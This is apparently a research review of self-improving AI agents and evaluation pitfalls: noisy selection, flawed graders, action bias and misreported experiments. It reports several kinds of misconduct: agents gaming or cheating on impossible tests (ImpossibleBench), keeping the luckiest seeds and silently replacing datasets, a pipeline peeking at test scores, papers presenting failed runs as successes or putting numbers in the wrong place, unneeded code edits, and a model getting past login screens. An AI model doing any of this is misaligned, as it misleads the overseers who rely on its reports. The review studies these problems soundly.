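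The table shows how many runs are needed for the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of those published leads. OfficeQA asks questions about US Treasury documents, and ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text. The last column shows how often one run per method would identify the best of the four text-based methods. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

| Benchmark | Runs for 1.2 points | Runs for 3.4 points | Runs for 6.6 points | Runs for 3.4 points, many tests per run | One run finds the best method |
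|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 | 33% |

These leads are over rival methods, so the numbers show that rankings of methods are often unreliable. Most published improvements may still be real, because the median reported gain over the unimproved starting version was larger, at 9.3 points.

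### Selection near chance

Zeng and colleagues then examined how well loops choose between candidates. They had a model write 100 skills, which are short documents of advice for an agent, and tested them on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They applied each selection rule to one or two attempts per skill and task, then used the remaining attempts to determine which skill was better.

None of the selection methods tested was reliably better than chance at picking the better of two skills. Choosing by the result of one attempt was correct 49.7% of the time, the selection rules of two published methods were correct 48.6% of the time, and language models that read the full record of an attempt were correct 45 to 49% of the time.

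This is partly unsurprising, because the skills were compared separately on each task. One attempt gave only a pass or a fail, so many pairs of skills tied. A real loop has more information because it adds up results from several tasks.

But complete runs had the same problem. Zeng and colleagues took runs of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, a method that rewrites skills, and retested every version the loops had produced. The loops had scored each version once on 18 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the gains by those scores were 6.9 to 9.0 points. With eight attempts per task, the gains were between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

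### Better candidates that the loops missed

Those loops might have failed because there was nothing better to find. To test this, Zeng and colleagues generated another 100 skills from one set of Terminal-Bench tasks and tried each skill 16 times on ten different tasks. A skill picked at random led to success in 49.2% of attempts. The estimated rate with the best skill for each task was 61.8%.

Most of that increase comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. Zeng and colleagues measured this with simulated sets of 100 equally good skills, which reached 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points reflect real differences between the skills. They also report that the best single skill across all ten tasks beat the average by 8.3 points. This is weaker evidence because, with 160 attempts per skill, luck alone could give the best of 100 a lead that large.

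The first set of skills also contained many improvements, and only about 30% of the skills (±14 points) were worse than the version the agent started with. In Hu and Tang's experiments, by contrast, most later rewrites were harmful.

The most direct evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who ran SkillOpt-Lite with 16 attempts per task at every selection step instead of one. The average final score over 16 runs rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best final skill rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary skill sometimes got a lucky score of about 80% that later candidates couldn't beat. This is the lock-in that Hu and Tang described, and it stopped progress within four rounds.

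A null result on Terminal-Bench can come from poor measurement even when the agent has written something better. The remedy multiplies the compute needed for each selection step by 16.

### Large gains from flawed grading

Some of the gains in these papers are far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest on twelve benchmarks and found that many came from grading errors.

On SpreadsheetBench, the grading program treated every formula as an empty cell. GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5% before optimisation and 64.6% after. Adding one sentence to the original prompt, telling the model to write values instead of formulas, raised the score from 33.5% to 62.5%. When Zeng and colleagues fixed the grader to calculate formulas, the original version scored 58.0% and the optimised version 64.7%.

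In LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice test, 85 of 177 questions included the option that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proven. That option was correct in all 85. An optimised skill taught models to choose it, which raised their scores by 27 to 37 points. The skill did not improve scores on questions without that option.

Across the benchmarks with flawed grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points after the repairs. More runs or a frozen control would not have exposed these errors, because the optimised versions scored higher every time. Most of the gains did not reflect improvement in the skill that the benchmark was supposed to measure.

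### Agents that learn from their own notes

Some self-improving agents have no selection step. They write notes after each task and use them in later tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested two such methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on web-browsing tasks, running each version three times and comparing it with the same agent without notes.

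On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the agent without notes scored 4.4 points higher in its best run than in its worst. Over all 812 tasks of the WebArena benchmark, the average success rate rose from 54.8% to 56.3% with ReasoningBank, a gain that could be noise (p = 0.23). With six runs per version, the gain was about the same and the p-value was 0.07.

Task order mattered more. WebArena begins with easier tasks, on which the agent can write useful notes. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's success rate fell to 49.8% in one order and 50.7% in another, an average of 4.5 points below the agent without notes. Agent Workflow Memory did slightly worse than ReasoningBank.

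Some of the notes were misleading. The agent could only use a browser, but it often wrote notes recommending programming interfaces it couldn't access. In one group of tasks, it estimated travel times from straight-line distances when a map failed to load. This sometimes gave a correct answer, so the agent noted the method and used it again. More detailed feedback and instructions for writing notes recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling.

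The results were better on VisualWebArena, where tasks also involve images. ReasoningBank was 0.7 points ahead of the agent without notes in the original task order, and 1.1 and 1.5 points ahead in the two shuffled orders. These gains are small, but they did not depend on starting with easy tasks.

### Spending the same computation on more attempts

An improvement loop uses a lot of computation, so a fair control should get the same amount. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a loop that rewrites an agent's scaffold with an unchanged scaffold that makes more attempts. Each approach was allowed five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench. The table shows average success rates for three models.

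| Approach | No access to the task's tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original scaffold, best of five attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Rewritten scaffold | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Without the tests, the agent had to pick the best of its five attempts itself, and this still worked better than rewriting the scaffold. The comparison is less fair when the agent has the tests, because it can check each attempt and needs only one success in five, while the 69.7% for the rewritten scaffolds is the success rate of a single attempt. When any success in five attempts was counted, the rewritten scaffolds reached 79.0%, still below the 82.0% for the agent with the tests.

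A better scaffold could still be useful, because a developer can reuse it on new tasks without running five attempts each time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore rewrote scaffolds using 45 tasks, chose among them with another 10 and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after the rewriting. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a gain of a few points, but it showed no sign of the apparent improvement from the search.

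*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports a similar pattern for loops that write programs. In four areas, including mathematical bounds and machine-learning competitions, at least one of two simple methods matched or beat a specialised loop with the same budget. One method asks a model for many independent programs, and the other shows it some of its earlier ones. (Taking the better of two simple methods does give them a slight advantage.)

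*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found the opposite for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Given the same model and 64 proposals per run, loops that revised earlier programs kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few attempts. These scores come from the data used for the search, so they may overstate the gains.

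### Which gains survived

Several other improvements remained after these stricter comparisons, as well as the gains from distillation and STaR. Where the table gives two numbers, each is for a different model.

| Improvement | Gain in points | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised prompts, HotpotQA | 5.5 to 7.6 | Repaired grading |
| Optimised prompts, HoVer | 7.8 to 13.2 | No grading flaw found |
| Optimised prompts, PUPA | 10.4 to 18.3 | No grading flaw found |
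| AHE scaffolds, SpreadsheetBench | 7.6 and 8.8 | Repaired grading, repeated runs |
| AHE and Meta-Harness scaffolds, ALFWorld | 16 to 32 | Repeated runs |
| Rewritten scaffolds, ARC-AGI-3 | 34.2 and 17.1 | Same number of actions |
| Rewritten scaffolds, EdgeBench games | 6.4 and 3.9 | Same running time |
| Four self-improving agents, FinEvo-Bench | 9.3 to 19.4 | Paired controls, shuffled tasks |

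HotpotQA and HoVer require an agent to find several articles before it can answer a question or check a claim, and the optimised prompts improved this search. PUPA tests whether an agent removes private details before passing on a request. One added sentence reproduced the full gain on PUPA, but the improvement was still real because the sentence asked for exactly the behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure.

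The SpreadsheetBench result is less clear. AHE gained 11 to 13 points on tasks that asked for a formula but 3 to 4 on the others. The repaired grader still accepted a calculated value in place of a formula, so the gain may have come largely from answers that didn't give users what they wanted.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to discover. With Claude Opus 4.8, rewriting the scaffold during play raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5. The rewritten scaffolds scored higher than the fixed one on 19 of the 25 games and lower on four. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compared successive images of the game. They adapted the scaffold to each game separately, so the result doesn't show that one improved scaffold would work on new games.

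*FinEvo-Bench* (2026) also gives agents a good chance to learn, with many financial cases of the same kind. All four agents improved when the cases were shuffled into three different orders, and their gains grew as they saw more cases. WebArena's tasks are more varied, which may be why notes helped less there.

The ALFWorld gains came from changing how many steps the agent remembers. The original agent remembered only its last two, and one run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. AHE and Meta-Harness, which can edit the agent's code, both found large improvements for two of the three models. HarnessLens, which can edit only instructions, skills and tool descriptions, found no improvement for the same two models. It keeps the original scaffold if no candidate passes its checks. Rejecting those candidates may have been correct, but a developer who used only HarnessLens would have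 missed a gain of about 30 points.

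## Why agents edit work that needs no change

Noise explains why a loop may keep a worthless change, but not why the agent proposed it. In most of the loops described so far, the agent has no choice, because every round requires a new candidate. But agents also change correct work when they are free to leave it alone. This action bias matters most where no acceptance rule can stop the change, for example when a company lets an agent handle bug reports by itself.

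### Two hundred bugs that were already fixed

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measured action bias with a benchmark called FixedBench. Agents received 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems in open-source Python projects, but the developers' fix for each bug had already been applied. The right response was to leave the program's code alone, although agents could add tests or edit comments and documentation without penalty.

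Bug reports that need no code change are common, because people often report a bug that someone else has already reported or fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues cite research in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of all bug reports.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. Depending on the model, the agents made unneeded changes to the code in 35 to 65% of cases, even though they could run the project's tests and the latest entry in the version history was the fix for the reported bug. When the researchers removed the history and left the agents to install the software themselves, Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 35% to 50%. Adding a test for the reported bug, which the code now passed, lowered the rate only to 27%.

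### What the request says about success

The basic prompt was just the bug report. Gloaguen and colleagues also tried three longer prompts on two of the models. The table shows how often each model made an unneeded edit.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
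| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Asking the agent to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse, perhaps because the prompt still ended with an instruction to fix something. Only the prompt that named "nothing to fix" as an acceptable result reduced unneeded edits, and it did not make the agents noticeably worse at fixing real bugs. On the original tasks, Sonnet 4.6 solved 72.5% with this prompt and 72.0% with the bug report alone.

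### Edits by agents that knew the bug was gone

To find out what led to an edit, Gloaguen and colleagues had another model label the actions in Sonnet 4.6's sessions. When given only the bug report, the agent left the code unchanged in 130 sessions and edited it in 70. It looked at the version history in 64% of the sessions without an edit and 31% of those with one. It tried to reproduce the bug in 49% of the sessions without an edit, and did so before editing in 30% of those with one.

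In 91% of the sessions without an edit, the agent stated that the bug was already fixed. It also said so in 26% of the sessions with an edit, or about 18 of the 70. Most unneeded edits therefore came from agents that had not discovered the fix. In 87% of the editing sessions the agent changed something similar to the reported problem, and in 47% at least one edit had no effect on what the program did. (The labelling model used this last category more often than human annotators.)

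Agents also sometimes edit code after recognising that the bug is gone. When a longer prompt told the agent to reproduce the bug and then fix it, the agent recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of sessions but left the code alone in only 65.5%. In at least 14% of sessions, then, it submitted an edit even though it had said there was nothing left to fix. With another longer prompt, which allowed it to change nothing, it recognised the fix about as often (81.0%) but left the code alone in 80.5% of sessions.

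More reasoning hardly helped agents avoid unneeded edits. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to extra high, the share of sessions without an unneeded edit rose from 61.5% to 65.8%. But the main experiment also used extra high, and its share was 60.5%. The two runs at the same setting therefore differed by 5.3 percentage points, more than the 4.3-point rise from low to extra high.

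### The opposite error on half-fixed code

An agent can also fail to change code that needs changing, which Gloaguen and colleagues call over-abstention. They tested this on 150 tasks in which a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had already applied a patch that did not solve the problem, so the right response was to edit the code.

| Model and prompt | Edited code that was already correct | Edited code that was still broken |
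|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, allowed to change nothing | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 39.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, allowed to change nothing | 11.5% | 6.4% |

A perfect agent would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. These agents edited the broken code no more often than the correct code. The two columns cover different tasks, and the half-fixed ones were harder, so small differences between them mean little. But the better prompt made the agents less likely to edit in both cases, and there is no sign that it helped them tell a good fix from a bad one.

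The agents rarely finished the repair. Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.7% of the half-fixed tasks with the bug report alone and 6.0% with the prompt that allowed it to leave the code unchanged. It solved 27.3% of the same tasks when it started from the original code, without the bad patch. The agents may have seen signs of an earlier repair and assumed it had worked.

An agent's statement that nothing needs changing is weak evidence on its own. It is stronger evidence if the same agent, with the same prompt, reliably makes changes when something is still wrong.

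### Unneeded edits when there is a real bug

Agents sometimes change too much even when a change is necessary. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small errors in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew how small the repair could be. In one example where changing a single line was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks that no test required.

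Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut excess editing by about a third on average, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Reasoning reduced excess editing for some models and increased it for others, and larger models did not consistently make smaller edits.

Results from full software projects are more reassuring. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined successful patches by 18 models, removing one block of changes at a time and rerunning the tests to see whether the patch still worked. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.3 times as many lines as the human developer, but much of the difference came from added tests and documentation. About 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% of the developers', and 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code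 than the developers did.

The result of this comparison depends on the method. When Goel and colleagues also checked how the program behaved with and without each block, the agents came out 4.5 points worse than the developers instead of 2.3 points better. That check favours the developers, because it counts a block as needed if it has the same effect as the developer's patch. Of the unneeded blocks tested, 89% changed what the program did.

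Goel and colleagues studied only successful repairs of real problems, so their results don't contradict FixedBench. An agent that writes small patches for real bugs can still patch code that has no bug.

### Is training the cause?

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that action bias comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. If nearly all the coding tasks require a change, the model rarely earns a reward for leaving code alone.

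Gloaguen and colleagues did not train a model to test this explanation. The effect of the prompts fits it, because the agents could often recognise a finished repair but treated it as a success only when told to. The effect also fits a simpler explanation that the researchers raise: a bug report implies that there is a bug, and models tend to go along with what a user implies.

Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence that rewards affect how much a model edits. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to repair programs with planted errors. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the repaired program passed its tests, while in another it also fell as the model changed more than necessary. The second version made about a quarter as much excess change (0.050 against 0.189 on their scale) and succeeded slightly more often (78% against 74%). It also kept its edits small on real bugs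 in Java, a language not used in this training, although it could repair only about 7% of them.

This shows that a different reward can reduce excess editing, but not that the usual rewards caused it. It also doesn't address the decision of whether to edit at all, because every program used in training contained an error.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a related problem. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and training rewarded attempts to get past the screen. Anthropic found the same behaviour in other computer tasks without this flaw. But every released Claude model in the follow-up test behaved this way, so the test can't show how much this training contributed.

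A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same coding tasks, except that some of the programs given to one copy would already be correct, and it would earn the reward on those only by leaving them unchanged. If the proposed explanation is right, that copy should make fewer unneeded edits on FixedBench and still repair half-fixed code. If it stopped repairing half-fixed code too, it would only have learned to act less often.

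### Turning right answers into wrong ones

Researchers saw a similar problem before agents worked on whole software projects. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled to improve their answers and sometimes became less accurate. A reply, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), found that self-correction could work if the prompt was unbiased and the model always chose its most likely next word.

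One reason for the failures is that a model asked to look for faults may find some that don't exist. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without extended reasoning made 342 answers worse and 233 better when they revised their work. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had wrongly criticised the original.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found better results with newer models. Self-correction improved the average performance of five models on every benchmark. The paper reports changes as a share of all questions, which makes it hard to see how often a model changed a right answer to a wrong one. The table converts these figures into the share of initially right answers that became wrong and the share of initially wrong answers that became right.

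| Model | Logic puzzles: spoiled | Repaired | Reasoning questions: spoiled | Repaired | Expert questions: spoiled | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 50% | 35% | 12% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 38% | 20% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 11% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 58% | 23% | 27% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | 100% | 3% | 25% | 27% | 16% |

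The logic puzzles ask for values that satisfy a formula, so a model can check its answer by substituting the values. On these puzzles, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. The other two sets of questions are multiple choice and much harder to check. On the expert questions, the models changed between a quarter and three quarters of their right answers to wrong ones, although many of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. Overall accuracy still rose because most of the first answers were wrong, which gave the models many more chances to correct an answer than to spoil one.

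The value of a review therefore depends on how good the work already is. On the reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 20% of its wrong answers. At those rates, a review does more harm than good once more than about a third of the answers are right. If all the answers are right, a review can only leave them alone or make them worse.

Even recent models can make new errors that offset much of what they gain from reviewing their work. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when an error in a simulation invalidates a research recommendation. When the models reviewed their choices, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 and made 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors.

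### When a user objects

A mistaken complaint can also make a model abandon correct work. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models on several tasks. In one set of code reviews, mistaken criticism led them to give up correct work in 9 to 28% of cases, and the newest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, had the lowest rate. On difficult academic questions, the rate fell from 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 7.5% for Argon. This is some evidence that newer models are less prone to needless revision, although it doesn't show how they would do on FixedBench.

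Telling a model to stand firm made it reject valid corrections as well. Bui found that it worked better to have the model write down its main claims, the checks that supported them and its confidence before it read the complaint. In the same code reviews, this reduced the rate to 0.2% or less for all five models. Writing the same notes after reading the complaint helped very little. Unlike the prompts in FixedBench, the notes gave the model specific evidence for judging the complaint.

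### Tasks that no honest attempt can complete

On FixedBench, the agent should report that the work is already done. Other benchmarks use tasks that are impossible as described, and the agent should say so. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any program that passed had to violate the instructions. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions rather than the tests, and the agents were free to point out the contradiction.

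On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 submitted a passing program 54% of the time. It already had instructions to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, but it kept receiving requests for further attempts. When agents could end the session by asking for human help, the rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Repeated attempts with feedback, which are normal in an improvement loop, raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%.

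More recent models still cheat on impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for a different set of these problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. In its later system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the situations that its behavioural tests don't cover well enough.

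Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. The UK's AI Security Institute found no clear trend in one of its evaluations and concluded that the details of training have a large influence. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more on agent tasks also more often invent answers to impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. The post treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency, since developers' priorities could explain both behaviors.

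An agent may also carry on when it lacks the tools for a task. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, found tools that several models had all needed to complete a task, and then removed them. They told the agents to judge first whether the task was possible and to stop if it was not. Nine models wrongly continued in 24 to 74% of cases, on average across four benchmarks. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate from 55% to 18%. (A model that always stopped would score perfectly on this measure.)

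Here, unlike on FixedBench, reasoning consistently helped. This may be because Cheng and colleagues had already told the agents that stopping was a valid response, so the agents only had to compare the task with a list of tools. An agent given only a bug report also has to realise that changing nothing would count as success.

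## How research agents read and report failed experiments

After an experiment in an automated research pipeline, an agent interprets the result, the pipeline selects which results to carry forward, and an agent writes them up. A null result can get lost at any of these steps, even if the experiment was sound.

### What agents conclude from their own results

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, checked what agents wrote about their experiments against the logs of what they had run. They did not run any agents themselves, but analysed 119 existing runs from three benchmarks:

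- PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to improve a small language model by further training (91 runs)
- Chip-Bench, where it improves a hardware design that a hidden program grades (20 runs)
- the nanoGPT speedrun, where it tries to beat the record for training a small language model quickly (8 runs)

The PostTrainBench agents included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

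A language model (Grok-4.6 for the speedrun and GLM-5.3 for the rest) reads each log five steps at a time. It picks out the agent's actions, such as running a test, and the agent's statements, such as predictions and beliefs. It must quote the log word for word for each item, and a program discards any item whose quote is not in the log. The model then answers narrow questions, such as whether a certain test bears on a certain prediction. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer is used. Finally, a program links every statement to the experiments that tested it. Only the result of an experiment can support or contradict a statement, however confidently the agent worded it.

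Most scores are the share of opportunities the agent took. In one run, the agent launched 62 experiments. It read and judged the results of only 30 of them without later withdrawing its judgement, so it scored 0.48. When the same model scored a log twice, the scores typically differed by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These scores measure how carefully an agent handles evidence, but not whether its conclusions are right. To check the conclusions, Shi and colleagues used the speedrun and Chip-Bench, which record the true result of each experiment. They counted an improvement as real if it beat the best earlier result in the same run. The table covers 310 speedrun experiments and 150 from Chip-Bench.

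| The agent's conclusion | Real improvement, speedrun | Real improvement, Chip-Bench | Agent built on it later, speedrun | Agent built on it later, Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the speedrun, results that agents called improvements were far more likely to be real improvements than results they dismissed. Even so, about five in six of the claimed improvements were not real. Shi and colleagues attribute this to variation between runs of the same configuration, which changed the score by more than most changes to the configuration did.

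On Chip-Bench, an improvement claimed by an agent was no more likely to be real than a result the agent had not commented on. One in five of the results that agents read as failures had beaten the run's best.

The comparison is strict, because an agent's claim of improvement counts as false if any earlier version was better, even if the change did beat the previous version. But some of the 16% may also be due to luck.

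Misreadings matter because agents act on them. On the speedrun, agents built on 91% of the results they took for improvements, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on a false win. An improvement loop with a good acceptance rule would have rejected many of these, but here the agents decided what to try next from their own reading of the results.

Many experiments never led to a conclusion. Agents reached a lasting verdict on 85% of their speedrun experiments, but on only 37% in PostTrainBench and 24% in Chip-Bench. If an agent never interprets a failed experiment, it can't learn from it or report it.

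In PostTrainBench, when the evidence contradicted an agent's idea, the agent often repaired the idea or explained why it had failed. GPT-5.6 did so in 43% of cases on average and GLM-5.2 in 67%, with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 in between. An agent that only notes "that did not work" and moves on gets no credit in this score, although that can be a good response to a null result.

The better runs may have been more willing to move on. On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. On Chip-Bench, the fourth and later attempts at an idea made up 36% of the experiments but brought only 10% of the real gain. These are correlations, and a run that is going well may simply have more ideas left to try.

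### Keeping the luckiest run

Shi and colleagues also checked whether agents broke the evaluation's rules, one of which was not to choose a random seed by its score. They found 36 violations by six models in PostTrainBench, and in most of them the agent had written training data from the test questions. GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 broke the rules less often than the other models, but in three of their four violations the agent reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the best-scoring run. The gpt-5.5 agent in *research loops and self-improvement* did much the same when its score was pure noise.

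Four violations are too few to estimate how common this is. But in those three cases the recipe hadn't changed, so anything the agent gained by switching seeds came from selection.

A pipeline can make this mistake even if no agent sets out to. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that turn an idea into a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They kept each system's default language models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the models could not have seen it before. In this task, a program has to discover a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

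Each system runs several versions of an experiment and then has a language model choose the most promising one. The model should base its choice on the validation score, because the test data are meant to be held out.

Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects and picked five versions of each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They recorded which version the system chose. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best validation score had the worst test score, and let the system choose again. A system that ignored the test scores would make about the same choices both times. The table shows how often the system chose each version, in 200 trials per column.

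| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original test scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores influenced both systems' choices, but they influenced The AI Scientist v2 more strongly. After the reversal, it chose the worst version about half the time, which it had never done before. The test set had become another selection set, so the score in the final paper was subject to the winner's curse. The experiment doesn't show how large the resulting overstatement is in ordinary use, where validation and test scores usually agree much better than they did here.

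In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the systems data in which 20 or 30% of the labels were wrong at random, so a method that used the data as given could reach a test accuracy of only about 80 or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies above this limit in four of its 20 runs, with 100% three times and 97.5% once. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or a dataset it had made itself, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

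Luo and colleagues did not find every fault they looked for. Neither system trained on the test data. When the systems had two equally valid measures of success, neither picked the more flattering one, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended partly on which measure its instructions listed first.

Newer agents have also submitted their luckiest runs. InnovationEval (Owen, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, examined whether agents can automate AI research. According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026), the agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew. When Owen removed the selection that the task's rules did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

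Choosing the best run separately for each dataset is especially misleading. Suppose an agent makes 16 equally good runs and tests each on ten datasets, with independent errors. If it submits the one run with the best average, that average will be about 0.56 standard deviations too high, because much of the luck cancels out across the datasets. If it takes the best of the 16 results on each dataset, every result will be about 1.77 standard deviations too high, and so will the average, no matter how many datasets are added.

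### Failed runs that became successes on paper

Even if the pipeline carries the right results forward, the agent that writes the paper can misreport them. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with little human help, three of which failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and evaluated the results. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code and the papers.

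The models consistently reported success when an experiment had clearly failed. One cause was that the evaluating agent read the coding agent's summary of each experiment instead of the raw logs, so it missed any failure the summary glossed over. In the papers, the models inflated modest results into "the first ever" work on a subject.

Some of these experiments had not tested the idea. In one, training had completed only 1% of its steps when it hit a time limit, so the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one. In another, the agents went on to test a new idea even though their baseline performed 95% worse than published results for the same method, so neither a success nor a failure would have meant much.

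Trehan and Chopra suspect that the optimism comes from training in which people reward a model for being agreeable, but they did not test this. Their account shows how a failed experiment can end up reported as a success, but they did not count how often this or any other problem occurred. The models they used are also more than a year old.

A report can also mislead by leaving out what blocked the work. If an agent reports that a method brought no improvement but omits that training stopped after 1% of its steps, the reader will think the method failed, even though the agent never properly tested it.

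### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked whether false results in AI-written papers are invented, using papers from *Into the Unknown*. In this benchmark, nine agents each wrote follow-up papers on 15 open problems in the computational and physical sciences. The agents used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

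They traced individual numbers from 18 papers back to the agents' files by hand. Of the 211 numbers that reported a result, 158 had a proper source and 53 did not. But 47 of those 53 did appear in the agent's files, where they belonged to a different run, metric or experiment. Only six had no source at all, and some of these may be figures the agent had calculated and not saved, or taken from earlier papers. Some examples of numbers in the wrong place:

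- The paper gave an accuracy of 0.9992 for the new method, but it was the baseline's result.
- The paper gave an average over three seeds, but the number came from a single seed.
- The paper gave an error of 0.045, but that was a standard deviation from a different experiment.
- The paper stated that a method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken.

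The first two errors could easily hide a null result. A method that achieved nothing may look like a success if the paper credits it with the baseline's score or reports the result from one lucky seed as an average. The other errors look more like carelessness. Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the errors by where the number came from, not by whether it made the agent's method look better, so we can't tell from their study how many errors favoured a positive result.

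The benchmark's own judge, GPT-6 Astra, also found mostly mismatches between what the papers reported and what the agents did. One paper described 400 rounds of training when the log showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. The papers' descriptions did not match the code in 52% of the checks on that point. The judge found selective reporting in only 5% of the relevant checks, but that is weak evidence that it was rare, since an omitted run is harder to spot than a wrong number.

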